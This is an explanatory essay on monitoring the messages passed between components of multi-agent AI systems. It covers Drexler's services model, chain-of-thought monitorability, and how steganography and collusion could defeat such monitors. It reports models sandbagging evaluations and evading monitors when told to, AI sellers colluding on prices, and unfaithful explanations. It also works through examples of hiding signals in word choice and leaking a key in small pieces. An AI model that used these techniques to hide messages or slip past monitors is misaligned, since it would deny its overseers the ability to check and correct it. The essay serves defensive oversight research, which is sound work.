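# Messages Between AI Components as a Point of Oversight, and What Could Defeat It

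## What the messages between AI components are, and what an overseer can do with them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers can build an AI system from several such models, or from several separately run copies of one model, and give each a limited part of the task. Each model or copy is called a component. When a component finishes its part, it sends another component a handoff message, such as a plan, a piece of code or a list of errors, so that work can continue. The component boundary is the point where the message leaves one component and enters another.

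Handoff messages interest people who work on AI safety because they are usually ordinary text, which a monitor can read as they pass between components, before anything further happens. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that inspects messages or behaviour and can raise an alarm or stop the work. How much protection monitoring these messages gives depends on whether they contain what the components actually tell one another, and whether a human can understand them.

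### A software-repair system in four parts

A system that repairs software faults might divide the work among four components. A planner reads the fault report and the program and works out what to change. A coder makes the change, a tester writes tests for it, and a reviewer accepts or rejects the result. Each component is a separate call to a language model. The developer's software sends the model standing instructions for the role and the material for the current job, and the model returns text. The same model can fill all four roles.

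*AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing system of this kind, with a debugger as a fifth component. Every component is OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions. The planner returns a short explanation and a list of steps. Each step names the component that should do it, describes the work and, where relevant, gives the file to change. The coder works from that description and the file. The tester receives the new code and the same description. If a test fails, the debugger receives the code and the error output, and has up to three attempts. The reviewer, called the critic, sees the original task and all the results and returns one word, pass or fail.

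Suppose an accountant complains that the monthly sales report omits everything sold on the last day of the month. The planner might send the coder this (invented) message:

> Step 1 is for the coder. In reports/monthly.py, the function select_sales keeps sales made before the last day of the month and drops those made on it. Make it keep both. Leave the tax calculation in the same file alone, because other reports use it. Return only the changed lines.

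| | Knows before the message | Knows after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The complaint, the program's files, and two other explanations that it considered and rejected | The same. It cannot yet tell whether the coder will follow the instruction |
| Coder | Its standing instructions and whatever the model learned in training | Also the file, the fault and one restriction, but nothing about the accountant or the rejected explanations |
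| Monitor | The complaint | Also the planner's diagnosis, which it can compare with the complaint now and with the coder's changes later |

Almost all the coder's information about this job comes from a few dozen words and one file, so anyone who changes the words can change the work. But the system that Kumar and colleagues built also keeps a store of past solutions and gives the planner the closest matches, so code from one job can influence the plan for another without appearing in any handoff between planner and coder. Any route by which components influence one another outside the sanctioned messages is a side channel, and a monitor that reads only those messages will miss it.

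### The same job done by one agent

An undivided agent is one model that plans and acts in a single continuous run. For software repair, *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) describes the typical loop as inspecting the code, proposing a patch, running the tests, and revising. The paper's examples include the commercial products Claude Code and Codex.

Such an agent also produces plenty of text, all of which a monitor can read. This includes the commands it issued, the test results that came back, and possibly a chain of thought, which is the text a model writes as its own working before it answers or acts. But the agent's work depends less on this text than the four-part system's work depends on its messages. An undivided agent that writes "the filter drops the last day" already has the complaint and the files in front of it, so it may repair the fault correctly even if that sentence is vague or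 wrong. The coder in the four-part system relies on the planner's description, and if that is wrong, the repair will probably be wrong too.

Components may also write a chain of thought, so an overseer of a divided system may be able to read both the messages and the reasoning. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) uses AutoGen, an open-source framework in which agents can record internal "thoughts" as log entries that other agents never receive.

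It is not always clear whether a system contains one agent or several. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described two ways to keep a model on track when a job involves more text than it can handle at once. One is to summarize the earlier work in place so that the same agent carries on. The other is to clear everything and start a fresh agent with a written account of the state of the work. The second method creates a boundary between components, even though the same model is on both sides.

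Developers mostly divide systems to get better results, and oversight is a by-product. *SGAgent* (2026) splits repair among an agent that locates the fault, one that suggests a repair and one that writes it. The paper concedes that these could be phases within a single agent, but separates them because long exploration dilutes the information that the last step needs and because the stages call for different kinds of reasoning. The Anthropic engineer used a separate evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work, and making the evaluator sceptical proved far easier than making the agent that did the work self-critical.

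These reasons may not last. Kumar and colleagues report that their five components resolved 40% of 300 real software issues, against 14% for a single call to the same model without tools and 12% for a single agent with tools, but the model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. An engineer at Anthropic used a planner, generator and evaluator to build a working game editor. This cost more than twenty times as much as using a single agent, whose version had a broken play mode. When a stronger model arrived, the engineer could stop splitting the build into short stages, and found the evaluator unnecessary on tasks the model already handled reliably alone. This is one engineer's experience with a handful of builds, but it suggests that boundaries between components that exist only to compensate for weak models may disappear as models improve, unless somebody wants them for another purpose.

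### What an overseer can do at a boundary

An overseer at a component boundary can read, log, rewrite, or block a message, and limit its length. The overseer can also swap a component to see what changes, and trace a fault to its source.

Reading and logging messages is already routine. OpenAI lists handoffs, input and output checks, human involvement and run tracing among the features of its developer kit for agents. AutoGen sends every message through a central queue, and Epperson and colleagues built a tool on that queue, AGDebugger, which shows users each message's sender, recipient and text and lets them step through the messages one at a time. The volume of messages makes them slow to read. On two web-research questions, a team of five agents exchanged 71 and 90 messages, or roughly 6,400 and 7,200 words. Participants who had 15 minutes to find the errors spent about ten of them reading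 before they tried an edit. Nobody can do this by hand for thousands of jobs a day, which is one reason to use an AI model as the monitor.

An overseer can also rewrite messages. AGDebugger saves the state of each agent before every message, so a user can return to an earlier point, edit what one agent told another and resume the work from there. In the repair example, an overseer could delete the warning about the tax calculation and see whether the coder then interferes with that calculation. Users rated this feature highest, at 4.9 out of 5. But only two of the eight people who tried to steer a failing team of agents to the exact right answer succeeded within half an hour, so being able to edit messages evidently does not guarantee control over the outcome.

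An overseer can block a message by holding it until it passes a check. Kumar and colleagues run each patch in an isolated container with no network access before the work proceeds. Anthropic's evaluator failed any stage of work that fell below a fixed threshold on any one criterion. This second kind of check depends on the evaluator's judgment. In early runs, it identified real faults and then approved the work anyway, and the engineer had to revise the evaluator's instructions several times.

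Length limits restrict how much a message can carry. A reviewer that may answer only pass or fail transmits at most one bit, whereas a planner that writes free text can transmit much more. A tight limit leaves less room for both unwanted and useful content. In the invented message, the warning about the tax calculation would probably be cut first.

An overseer can run a controlled comparison by swapping one component. The overseer gives the same planner's message to a different model in the coder's role, and if the result changes, the coder caused the change. A single comparison proves little, because a model's output can vary from one run to the next. A blunter test is to remove components altogether. On 100 issues, the full system of Kumar and colleagues resolved 42, compared with 38 without the critic and 19 without the planner. The Anthropic engineer first removed several parts at once,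 could not tell which of them had mattered, and went back to removing one at a time.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines fault tracing more formally. It represents a failed run as a sequence of outputs h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, each from one agent, and defines the source of the failure as the earliest step *e* whose error ultimately causes it. A tracing method names a step *ê*. Step accuracy is the probability that *ê* = *e*, and agent accuracy is the probability that the method names the right agent. If the coder goes wrong at step 2 and the method points to the coder's later output at step 5, the answer counts as correct for agent accuracy but not for step accuracy. The definition also covers single-agent systems, where agent accuracy is trivial because there is only one agent to name.

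*DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure. If the planner names the wrong file, the repair fails because of that mistake, even if the coder edits the file flawlessly and all the tester's tests pass. Kumar and colleagues examined 30 failed repairs and found that 12 went wrong in locating the fault, often because the planner had found the main file but missed others that depended on it.

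Long records make tracing a failure harder. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) attributes part of language models' difficulty with the task to redundant and noisy logs, and *DCFA* notes that existing methods do worse on long runs. *DoVer* (2025) edits the suspect message, replays the run and checks whether the failure goes away, which is a stronger test than reading the logs. The method needs detailed logs and saved states to return to, and it cannot help when a component lacks the ability to do its job.

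### Drexler's services model

The idea that advanced AI as a whole might take this form is older than today's language models. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed thinking of AI as a set of services, such as translation, design or testing, in which broad services employ and coordinate narrower ones. Drexler called this model Comprehensive AI Services and offered it as an alternative to the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. One of the services develops new services, so the set can in principle come to cover any task, and its general intelligence belongs to the whole set rather than to any one service. Functions that would be hidden inside a single agent are divided among distinct components with defined relationships, which Drexler counted among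 the model's advantages for safety. The repair system is a small example of this pattern, although one general model fills every role in it.

### Three threats, and the evidence about them

Steganography means hiding a message inside another that looks innocent. For example, the planner might write "make it keep both" to request an honest repair and "have it keep both" to tell the coder to leave a security hole. Neither phrase would look odd to a monitor.

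Collusion is cooperation between components towards a goal their overseers have not approved, whether or not the components exchange messages. In a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and sellers with no direct channel still used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny. The sellers were competitors in a market rather than parts of one pipeline, but the second result shows why reading messages may not be enough.

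Optimization pressure, the third threat, requires no concealment. Developers may use joint training, which adjusts several components together based on a reward for the whole system's result. That reward need not depend on whether a human can follow the messages. The planner's instruction might shrink to "qv7 both ~t", which the coder carries out correctly but no engineer can decode. Developers may also replace text with a latent handoff, which passes a model's internal numerical states directly to another model. Either change reduces legibility, the degree to which a competent human reader can recover what a message means to its receiver. Drexler regarded optimization as helpful because it focuses a component on its task. He may be right, but optimization could still make the messages unreadable.

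No single kind of evidence can settle how serious these threats are. Theory can show what is possible, for instance that a code exists which no monitor could detect, but not whether any model would come to use it. An experiment can produce the behaviour under chosen conditions, but if the researchers rewarded the model for hiding information, the result is weak evidence of how often hiding would arise without the reward. Incident records, including those from 2026, show what has happened in systems in real use. They contain only the cases that somebody noticed and disclosed, and rarely include how many similar systems ran without trouble.

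## The argument that component boundaries help oversight

In 2019 Drexler argued that people could oversee AI systems at the boundaries between components without understanding what happens inside each one. He accepted that deep learning, the method behind today's language models, produces systems whose inner workings people mostly cannot read, and he thought it unwise to count on that changing. But developers decide what information a component receives and what its training rewards, and they can shape and watch what passes from one component to the next.

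### Opaque parts in a system people can follow

Drexler bases his argument on what a component lacks. Information missing from its inputs, in both training and use, will be missing from its outputs. Inference can fill some gaps, but no system could deduce a Wikipedia article from physics without any knowledge of language. A component's skills are also limited. A translation system cannot steer a car, and its developers can be sure of that without understanding how it translates.

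These limits carry over from one component to the next. If the planner in a software-repair system never sees the customer database, nothing it sends the coder can contain a customer's address, and the coder cannot pass the address to the tester. As Drexler put it, a component cannot transfer information it does not have, "regardless of how internal communications are encoded". An overseer who controls what enters the system can therefore rule out some content in every later message without reading any of them. Because a component's memory is digital, developers can also erase what it learned during a job once the job is done.

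A penalty on computing power is another constraint in the argument. If developers impose one, training will tend to remove abilities that a component's task does not need. Training is also less likely to develop an ability inside the component if an efficient outside tool already provides it. The component must then call the tool to use that ability, and an overseer can see the call. Drexler imagined a system that organizes food production. Its requests to cooking and delivery services would be unremarkable, but a request to a service that helps synthesize nerve poisons should raise an alarm, even if nobody can follow the system's reasoning.

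For messages that people cannot read, Drexler suggested training a second network to extract a particular kind of information. For example, if the second network can recognize images from the messages, they must contain image information, and if it cannot, they probably do not. He limited this method to representations that are not "adversarially opaque", meaning that nothing has shaped them to prevent this extraction. If something has, a failed extraction is only weak evidence that the information is absent, so the argument depends heavily on whether the messages contain hidden codes.

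Drexler did not claim that any one of these measures would be necessary or sufficient, and one of his premises has weakened since. His examples were narrow systems for vision, translation or planning a vehicle's route, whereas the coder in a present-day repair system is a general language model. It was trained on much of the public web and can write a security hole without the planner's help. A boundary can still withhold facts about the specific case, such as the accountant's complaint, a customer's address or a password created this morning, but not general knowledge that the component acquired in training.

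### What ordinary language adds

These advantages would remain if components exchanged strings of numbers instead of words. The limits that come from missing information would apply equally, and an overseer could still count the messages, cap their length or block them.

When components exchange messages in ordinary language, people can read them. A trained extractor detects only what its developers thought to look for, such as whether a message contains image information. Someone reading "leave the tax calculation alone, because other reports use it" can notice a problem that nobody had listed in advance, and can correct the sentence. Both components also learned the ordinary meanings of these words from human writing before anyone connected them. As long as nobody trains the components together, there is some reason to expect the coder to interpret the sentence much as an engineer would.

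Language also has drawbacks for oversight. Components can say the same thing in many ways, so their choice of wording could carry a hidden code. A fluent message may also look complete when it leaves something out.

### How much a message can carry

Information theory gives the point about absent information a precise form. Suppose the tester has to connect to a real database with a secret key that the coder should never learn. Let S be the key, M the message from the tester to the coder, and Y whatever the coder then does. If the key can affect the coder's action only through the message, then

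I(S;Y) ≤ I(S;M) ≤ H(M)

H(M), the entropy of the message, measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about which message the tester will send. If each possible message m has probability p(m), then H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m). I(S;M), the mutual information between the key and the message, is the average number of bits by which seeing the message reduces uncertainty about the key. I(S;Y) is the same measure for the key and the coder's action. So the coder's action can reveal no more about the key than the message does, and the message can reveal no more than H(M) bits on average.

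The proof is short. The information that M and Y jointly give about S is the same whichever of them an observer sees first, so

I(S;M) + I(S;Y|M) = I(S;Y) + I(S;M|Y)

where the vertical bar means "given". The premise makes I(S;Y|M) zero, because someone who has read the message learns nothing more about the key by watching the coder. Mutual information is never negative, so I(S;Y) cannot exceed I(S;M). This half of the result is known as the data processing inequality. The other half follows from I(S;M) = H(M) − H(M|S), since the entropy H(M|S) cannot be negative either.

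Suppose the overseer allows the tester to send only one of eight fault codes. Each call then passes at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the entropy when all eight codes are equally likely. One call could cut the possible values of a random 128-bit key from 2¹²⁸ to 2¹²⁵ at best, which is of no practical use. Over 1,000 calls, however, the limit rises to 3,000 bits, enough to send 23 such keys.

| What the tester can vary | Most bits per call | Most bits over 1,000 calls | Calls needed to pass a 128-bit key |
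|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 1,000 | 128 |
| One of eight fault codes | 3 | 3,000 | 43 |
| One of eight fault codes, sent after one of eight distinguishable delays | 6 | 6,000 | 22 |

In normal use, a message may carry less than the maximum. If a reviewer passes nine patches in ten, its verdicts have an entropy of about 0.47 bits each. An overseer who distrusts the reviewer should still assume each verdict can carry a full bit, because the reviewer could start failing patches more often.

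Erasing the coder's memory after each job would stop the coder from assembling the key piece by piece. But the coder's edits remain in the program, where somebody else could collect the pieces, so the overseer also needs to limit the total number of calls or change the key before enough of it leaks.

### Where the limit stops protecting anyone

The inequality depends on the key reaching the coder only through the message. The delays in the table already break this condition for a monitor that reads the fault codes but ignores when they arrive. The store of past solutions in Kumar and colleagues' repair system would also break it if the tester could write to that store. With a side channel C, the limit becomes H(M) + H(C), and an overseer who does not know that C exists cannot calculate this limit.

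Copies of the same model raise a different problem because they have identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. They therefore share far more information than any message between them could carry. The tester doesn't need to explain to the coder how to weaken a login check. If both copies would produce the same list of eight ways to do it, "fault 5" is enough to pick one. The message still carries only 3 bits, and the inequality still holds for the database key, which is not in the weights. But limiting the information in a message does not necessarily limit the harm it can cause, since one bit can be enough to signal a component to start something it can already do. Two copies might even settle on the same action with no message at all, which is one reason researchers disagree about how easily components would collude.

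Identical weights also weaken the checks that components make on one another. Drexler listed competing proposals and independent review among the advantages of his services model, but noted that these checks work only if the reviewers are independent. When one model fills every role, the reviewer may well miss the same faults that the coder missed.

Harm can also be spread over messages that are each harmless. A planner might tell the coder on Monday to add a test mode that skips the login page, on Tuesday to let a settings file switch test modes on, and on Wednesday to let users upload their own settings files. Each request is ordinary, but together they let any user in without a password. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which documents the safety testing of the company's most capable broadly deployed model at the time, describes a similar difficulty with human users. In its tests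 on self-harm and violence, a harmful intention is usually not apparent from any single message, though it may be from the whole conversation. A monitor of components likewise has to read the whole record. Limiting each message doesn't help, because all three instructions are short and the coder needs every word.

### Handoff messages and chains of thought

An overseer could instead leave the agent undivided and read its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this method alongside others. It argued that systems that "think" in human language give overseers a rare chance to look for an intention to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would go undetected and that the chance might not last. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described the method as potentially far more effective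 than watching actions and outputs alone, and in March 2026 OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor.

The method's weakness is that a model does not have to write down its reasoning. Unlike the coder, which depends on the planner's message, an undivided agent can get from the complaint to an action through internal calculation that never appears as text. Because writing is only one route from information to action, no inequality limits what the agent does by what it writes.

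Anthropic researchers saw the effect in April 2025, when they added hints to test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The article also describes later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, other measures classed as faithful more than half of the explanations that the original test had judged unfaithful. The omissions may therefore be less serious than the first figures suggest, but a monitor looking for explicit mentions of the hint would still miss it.

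In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and inferred that the risk of evasion might largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do under instruction but are much weaker evidence of how often it would do so unprompted. In other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions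 less often than Sol.

Later reports suggest that Astra is part of a trend. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Reasoning without writing improved as the underlying models got better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text written by other models could both increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers called both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the frontier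 models that the UK's AI Security Institute tests before release, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

Handoff messages have some protection against this kind of decline. Gizmodo quotes a finding from the Astra system card that merely telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately. A planner that cut its messages in the same way would leave the coder without instructions, and the repair would suffer. This protection may weaken as models improve, because a better coder can work out more for itself and the planner may be able to say less without harming the repair. The coder also needs to know what to change but rarely why, so a planner with a bad motive can leave the motive out of its message, whereas an agent thinking through a hard problem in text may write it down.

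For that reason, when components write a chain of thought as well as messages, an overseer would want to read both. But more text does not always help a monitor. Exame reports a simulation by the AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of violations by another. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full chain of thought. The chain of thought may have included plausible explanations that made violations look acceptable. OpenAI has not explained the result or published the number of records, so the result may not generalize.

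Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for writing chains of thought with high mutual information with their outputs, the quantity in the inequality above. Monitoring improved in all three models that started with degraded chains of thought. The method makes the text more informative about the answer, but the model can still reach the answer without using the text.

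Even a single agent with no separate components does something like a handoff to itself when it summarizes its earlier work, because it loses whatever the summary omits unless it has stored that elsewhere. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI now runs an automated review at these points and at the end of each turn, in its most advanced training runs and its internal use of Codex.

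### Whether capable systems will stay divided

Component boundaries help an overseer only if developers keep building them. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubted that a world of bounded services would last. He was broadly sympathetic to the idea that such services would take over most cognitively difficult jobs before any single system could do everything. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, and weak ones would be hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

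Part of the difficulty is that many tasks do not divide cleanly. To write his critique, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and revise it as he went. He could not see how one service could understand the ideas and another write about them. A bug caused by interactions among forty files poses the same problem, because the planner has to compress its representation of the whole program into a message the coder can use.

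Ngo's objection to human-readable interfaces bears most directly on handoff messages. He did not dispute that advanced AI might consist of parts, but he thought that if people had to specify, or even understand, how the parts communicate, the system would lose to one that had learned its own arrangements, because people do not know what the best internal representations look like. He noted that end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system to improve its final result, was already beating other approaches on relatively simple tasks. If he is right, passing text between components makes a system less competitive, and developers will be tempted to remove the text through joint training or latent handoffs.

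Drexler thought end-to-end training had limited reach. A general system has many unrelated jobs, and he doubted that a single reward could train it well for both conversation and driving. He also expected components that learn one subject in depth to handle unexpected situations better. A system trained only on roads will seldom see a child chasing a ball, for example, though this is common in playgrounds. These are reasons to expect specialized parts, but they do not show that the parts would communicate in a form people can read. Drexler acknowledged that distinct components could still have deeply integrated internal representations.

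His doubts about training one system for many jobs have held up less well. In 2019, Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of the report illustrated the services model with Google Translate and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, two separate AIs that nobody had reason to merge. Alexander was already unsure how far this would go. He noted that people handle problems with few precedents, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, by drawing on common sense from thousands of other fields, and he expected pressure to build agents eventually. A single language model now does the planning, coding and reviewing in a repair system. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots" to the Astra system card, describing them as always-on agents built to handle everything.

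This counts against the services model as a forecast, but less clearly against boundaries as a safety measure. Developers can still divide a general model's work by giving separate copies narrow jobs and limited information. Because the copies would share their weights, the overseer would have to rely on withholding the facts of the case. The safety argument also does not require the market to favour divided systems. Drexler offered his model partly as a recommendation, and a developer could keep readable boundaries in dangerous work even if they made the system perform somewhat worse.

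When work is divided among components, something still has to coordinate it. Ngo argued that combining many services for new tasks would require a broad understanding of the world and long-term planning. An "overseer service" with those abilities (a coordinator rather than a monitor) might use the other services to pursue goals of its own. The planner in the repair system is a small example of such a coordinator. It sees the complaint and all the files, so limits on information constrain it less than any other component. But if it has no tools of its own, it can act only by instructing other components, and a monitor can read those instructions. Ngo expected Drexler to answer that the coordinator could itself consist of bounded services, and thought their real disagreement was over how competitive such an arrangement would be.

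Competition would also push companies to remove human overseers. Ngo argued that if a chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's advice or another's execution, the company has no reason to keep the executive, and its separate systems may merge into one with an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. A human who approves each handoff message faces the same pressure, because each approval takes time that a rival without such checks would save.

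## How much can be hidden in ordinary-looking text

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden reads every message between them, allows the exchange as long as the messages look harmless, and will put both prisoners in solitary confinement if one appears to be in code. Encryption would hide the plan, but an encrypted note would give them away, so they have to hide the fact that they are discussing an escape. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, date the scientific study of steganography from this puzzle, known as the prisoners' problem.

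Simmons had nuclear arms control in mind. According to Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report information such as the number of missiles, but not their location. Each side had to work out how the other's equipment might secretly send other information. An overseer of AI components is in much the same position. In the software-repair system, the overseer wants the planner's messages to tell the coder what to change and to carry no other information.

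### What it means for a hidden message to be undetectable

A warden who only reads has to decide whether a message is innocent or carries something extra. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated this as a statistical test between two distributions. One, P_C, gives the probability of each possible text when nothing is hidden. The other, P_S, gives the probability of each text when something is. Cachin measured the security of a hiding scheme by the relative entropy between them:

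D(P_C‖P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

where the sum runs over every possible text x. The smaller the value, the less a monitor can learn by reading. At zero the two distributions are identical, so every text is exactly as likely with hidden content as without it. A monitor that reads such a message has no more reason to suspect it than before, and neither a cleverer monitor nor a faster computer would help.

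Suppose an honest planner writes "make it keep both" in 80% of its messages and "have it keep both" in the other 20%, while a dishonest planner uses the choice as a signal and needs each version half the time. The relative entropy D between the two patterns is about 0.28 bits per message. Under Cachin's bound, a monitor that never accuses an honest planner misses at least 2^(−D) of dishonest messages, or 82% here. Relative entropies of independent messages add up, so over 20 messages D is about 5.6 bits and the minimum share missed falls to 2%. In those 20 messages, the dishonest planner uses "have" about ten times, compared with about four for the honest one. But if the dishonest planner needs "have" only one time in five, D is zero and the monitor can't distinguish the two planners by this wording, however many messages it reads.

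Long records help a monitor against a sender that imitates innocent text imperfectly. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, gives the usual rule that the amount such a sender can hide without being caught grows roughly with the square root of the number of messages. For small changes, relative entropy grows with the square of the amount hidden in each message, so a sender that wants to keep the total relative entropy constant has to hide less in each one. If it can safely hide 50 bits in 100 messages, it can hide about 500 in 10,000, rather than 5,000. As an exception, *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points to models in which the hidden content grows in proportion to the number of messages, and attributes the difference to disagreement over what counts as a realistic way of hiding.

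A sender can reach zero only if it knows the distribution of innocent text. Anderson thought the contest between sender and warden depended entirely on this. If anyone could model ordinary text perfectly, any string of hidden bits would have an innocent-looking equivalent, and the warden would have to let it through. No one has such a model of human writing, but a language model is itself the source of the text it would have to imitate, so it is in a considerably better position than a human prisoner.

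Hopper and colleagues showed that hiding a message from a realistic monitor does not require perfect concealment, only that no monitor with feasible computing power can distinguish text containing a hidden message from ordinary text. They proved that such hiding is possible in principle wherever messages are unpredictable enough, provided that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography already depends on the assumption that they exist. The proof also assumes that the sender can sample innocent messages freely and independently, which Hopper and colleagues warned a human writer might be unable to do. The theorem therefore rules out any guarantee that reading alone will be enough, but it does not establish how often a particular system would fail to meet its conditions.

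To detect hidden messages, the monitor needs to know what innocent text looks like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that this is circular for the reasoning of language models, because collecting innocent examples requires already being able to tell which ones are innocent. Normal text also differs from one model to the next, and odd wording can be a harmless by-product of training.

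They propose to look at the receiver instead, because useful hidden content should eventually affect what the receiver does. Their "steganographic gap" is how much more a message helps the receiver than it helps a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. If the planner's message raises the coder's success on some task by 30 percentage points and the trusted model's by 10, the gap is 20 points. The overseer has to choose the right task, though, because a hidden request for a security hole may make no difference to how well the coder repairs the sales report.

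### How much free wording can carry

A message can carry hidden content because its author can usually say the same thing in several ways. If a planner has eight equally good wordings for an instruction, its choice among them can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits without changing the instruction. Anderson's general upper limit on hidden content is the entropy of all the permitted texts minus the entropy of what they are supposed to report. Unlike the previous section's limit on a whole message, this limit excludes the sanctioned content.

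Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the planner can choose between two equally natural wordings once in every ten tokens. It could then hide 50 bits in a 500-token message. A yes-or-no signal takes one bit, and picking out one file from a thousand takes ten. The 128-bit database key from the earlier example would take three messages. A 10,000-word report would take about 1,200 messages, even if compression reduced it to one bit per character, or some 60,000 bits.

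One bit in ten tokens is a cautious figure. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, measured the entropy of answers to varied instructions from Llama 2, a small model of the time, and found an average of 783 bits in about 1,274 characters. At that rate, and at four characters to a token, 500 tokens would have around 1,200 bits of entropy, and the invented planner's 50 hidden bits are about 4% of that. But the 1,200 bits include choices about what to say as well as how to say it, and many of those choices would look strange if the planner made them for any reason other than the task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) also rates the capacity for hiding information by rephrasing whole sentences as low compared with changing individual words.

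### Fixed formats, short messages and rewriting

A fixed format removes the choice of wording. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, studied the rules computers follow to exchange data, which define the meaning of every field. A program that knows these rules can put each field into a standard form without harming the traffic, and they concluded that this can completely eliminate certain hidden channels. This is harder with pictures, because no rule defines exactly which details matter.

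The planner could fill in a form with the name of a file, the name of a function and one of twelve kinds of change. It would then have no choice of wording, though it would still choose which file to name. The form would also have no place for a warning that other reports depend on the tax calculation. An overseer could add a field for warnings, but if the field accepts free text, the planner can choose its wording again.

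If every ten tokens can carry one hidden bit, a 50-token limit allows five hidden bits per message. The overseer also has to limit the total for the whole job, as with the tester's fault codes. But an explanation that needs 200 tokens will not fit, and the coder will have to guess at the rest.

The overseer can also have another component rewrite each message before it arrives, much as wartime censors did. Anderson tells of a censor in the United States who changed "father is dead" in a telegram to "father is deceased" and got the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The sender had evidently relied on the exact word, so the change broke the signal.

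Roger and Greenblatt tested the idea on language models by hiding random strings of bits in answers, having GPT-3.5 rewrite the answers, and then trying to recover the strings. When the rewriting model also saw the question and kept only what was relevant to answering it, no scheme they tested conveyed more than about 3 bits per kilobyte of text on average. On mathematics questions, the quality of the answers hardly fell. On general instructions, the rate at which a judging model preferred the answers to a reference fell by 8%. At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5 to rewrite GPT-4's output would have increased the cost by 5% and the waiting time by 50%.

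If the same rate held for the planner's messages, which is far from certain, rewriting and checking would cut the hidden content of 500 tokens from 50 bits to 6.

| Hidden content | Bits | Messages of 500 tokens | The same, rewritten and checked | Messages of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no signal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One file out of 1,000 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A 128-bit key | 128 | 3 | 22 | 26 |
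| A report of 10,000 words | 60,000 | 1,200 | 10,000 | 12,000 |

These measures are most useful against theft of large amounts of data. They do little about a one-bit signal.

The component that rewrites messages has to be independent of the sender, because a copy of the sender might recognize the hidden content and preserve it. Roger and Greenblatt wanted the rewriting done by a model too weak to read the code, but noted that if the best models become far stronger than any model that is safe to use for this, the rewritten text may lose too much of the original's quality. Their hiding schemes and models date from 2023, so 3 bits per kilobyte is not an upper limit for the systems of 2026. However, *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) finds that the secure schemes it reviews offer no principled guarantees against a monitor that alters messages, so an overseer who rewrites messages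 is better protected than one who only reads them.

### Why rewriting cannot remove what the meaning carries

The censor's new telegram still said that the father had died. If the sender and receiver had agreed that any death in the family meant "sail tonight", changing the word would not have blocked the signal. A rewriter that preserves a message's meaning also preserves any signal that depends only on that meaning.

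Planners make such choices constantly. Changing either the date filter or the date passed to it might fix the accountant's fault. If so, the planner's choice between them can carry one bit, and a rewriter that obscured the choice would leave the coder unable to do its job. Roger and Greenblatt give other cases. A writer may pick one of many examples to illustrate a point, and a weaker model may be unable to replace it with one that is as good. In program code, the order of two function calls may be arbitrary or essential, and only someone who understands the whole program can tell which.

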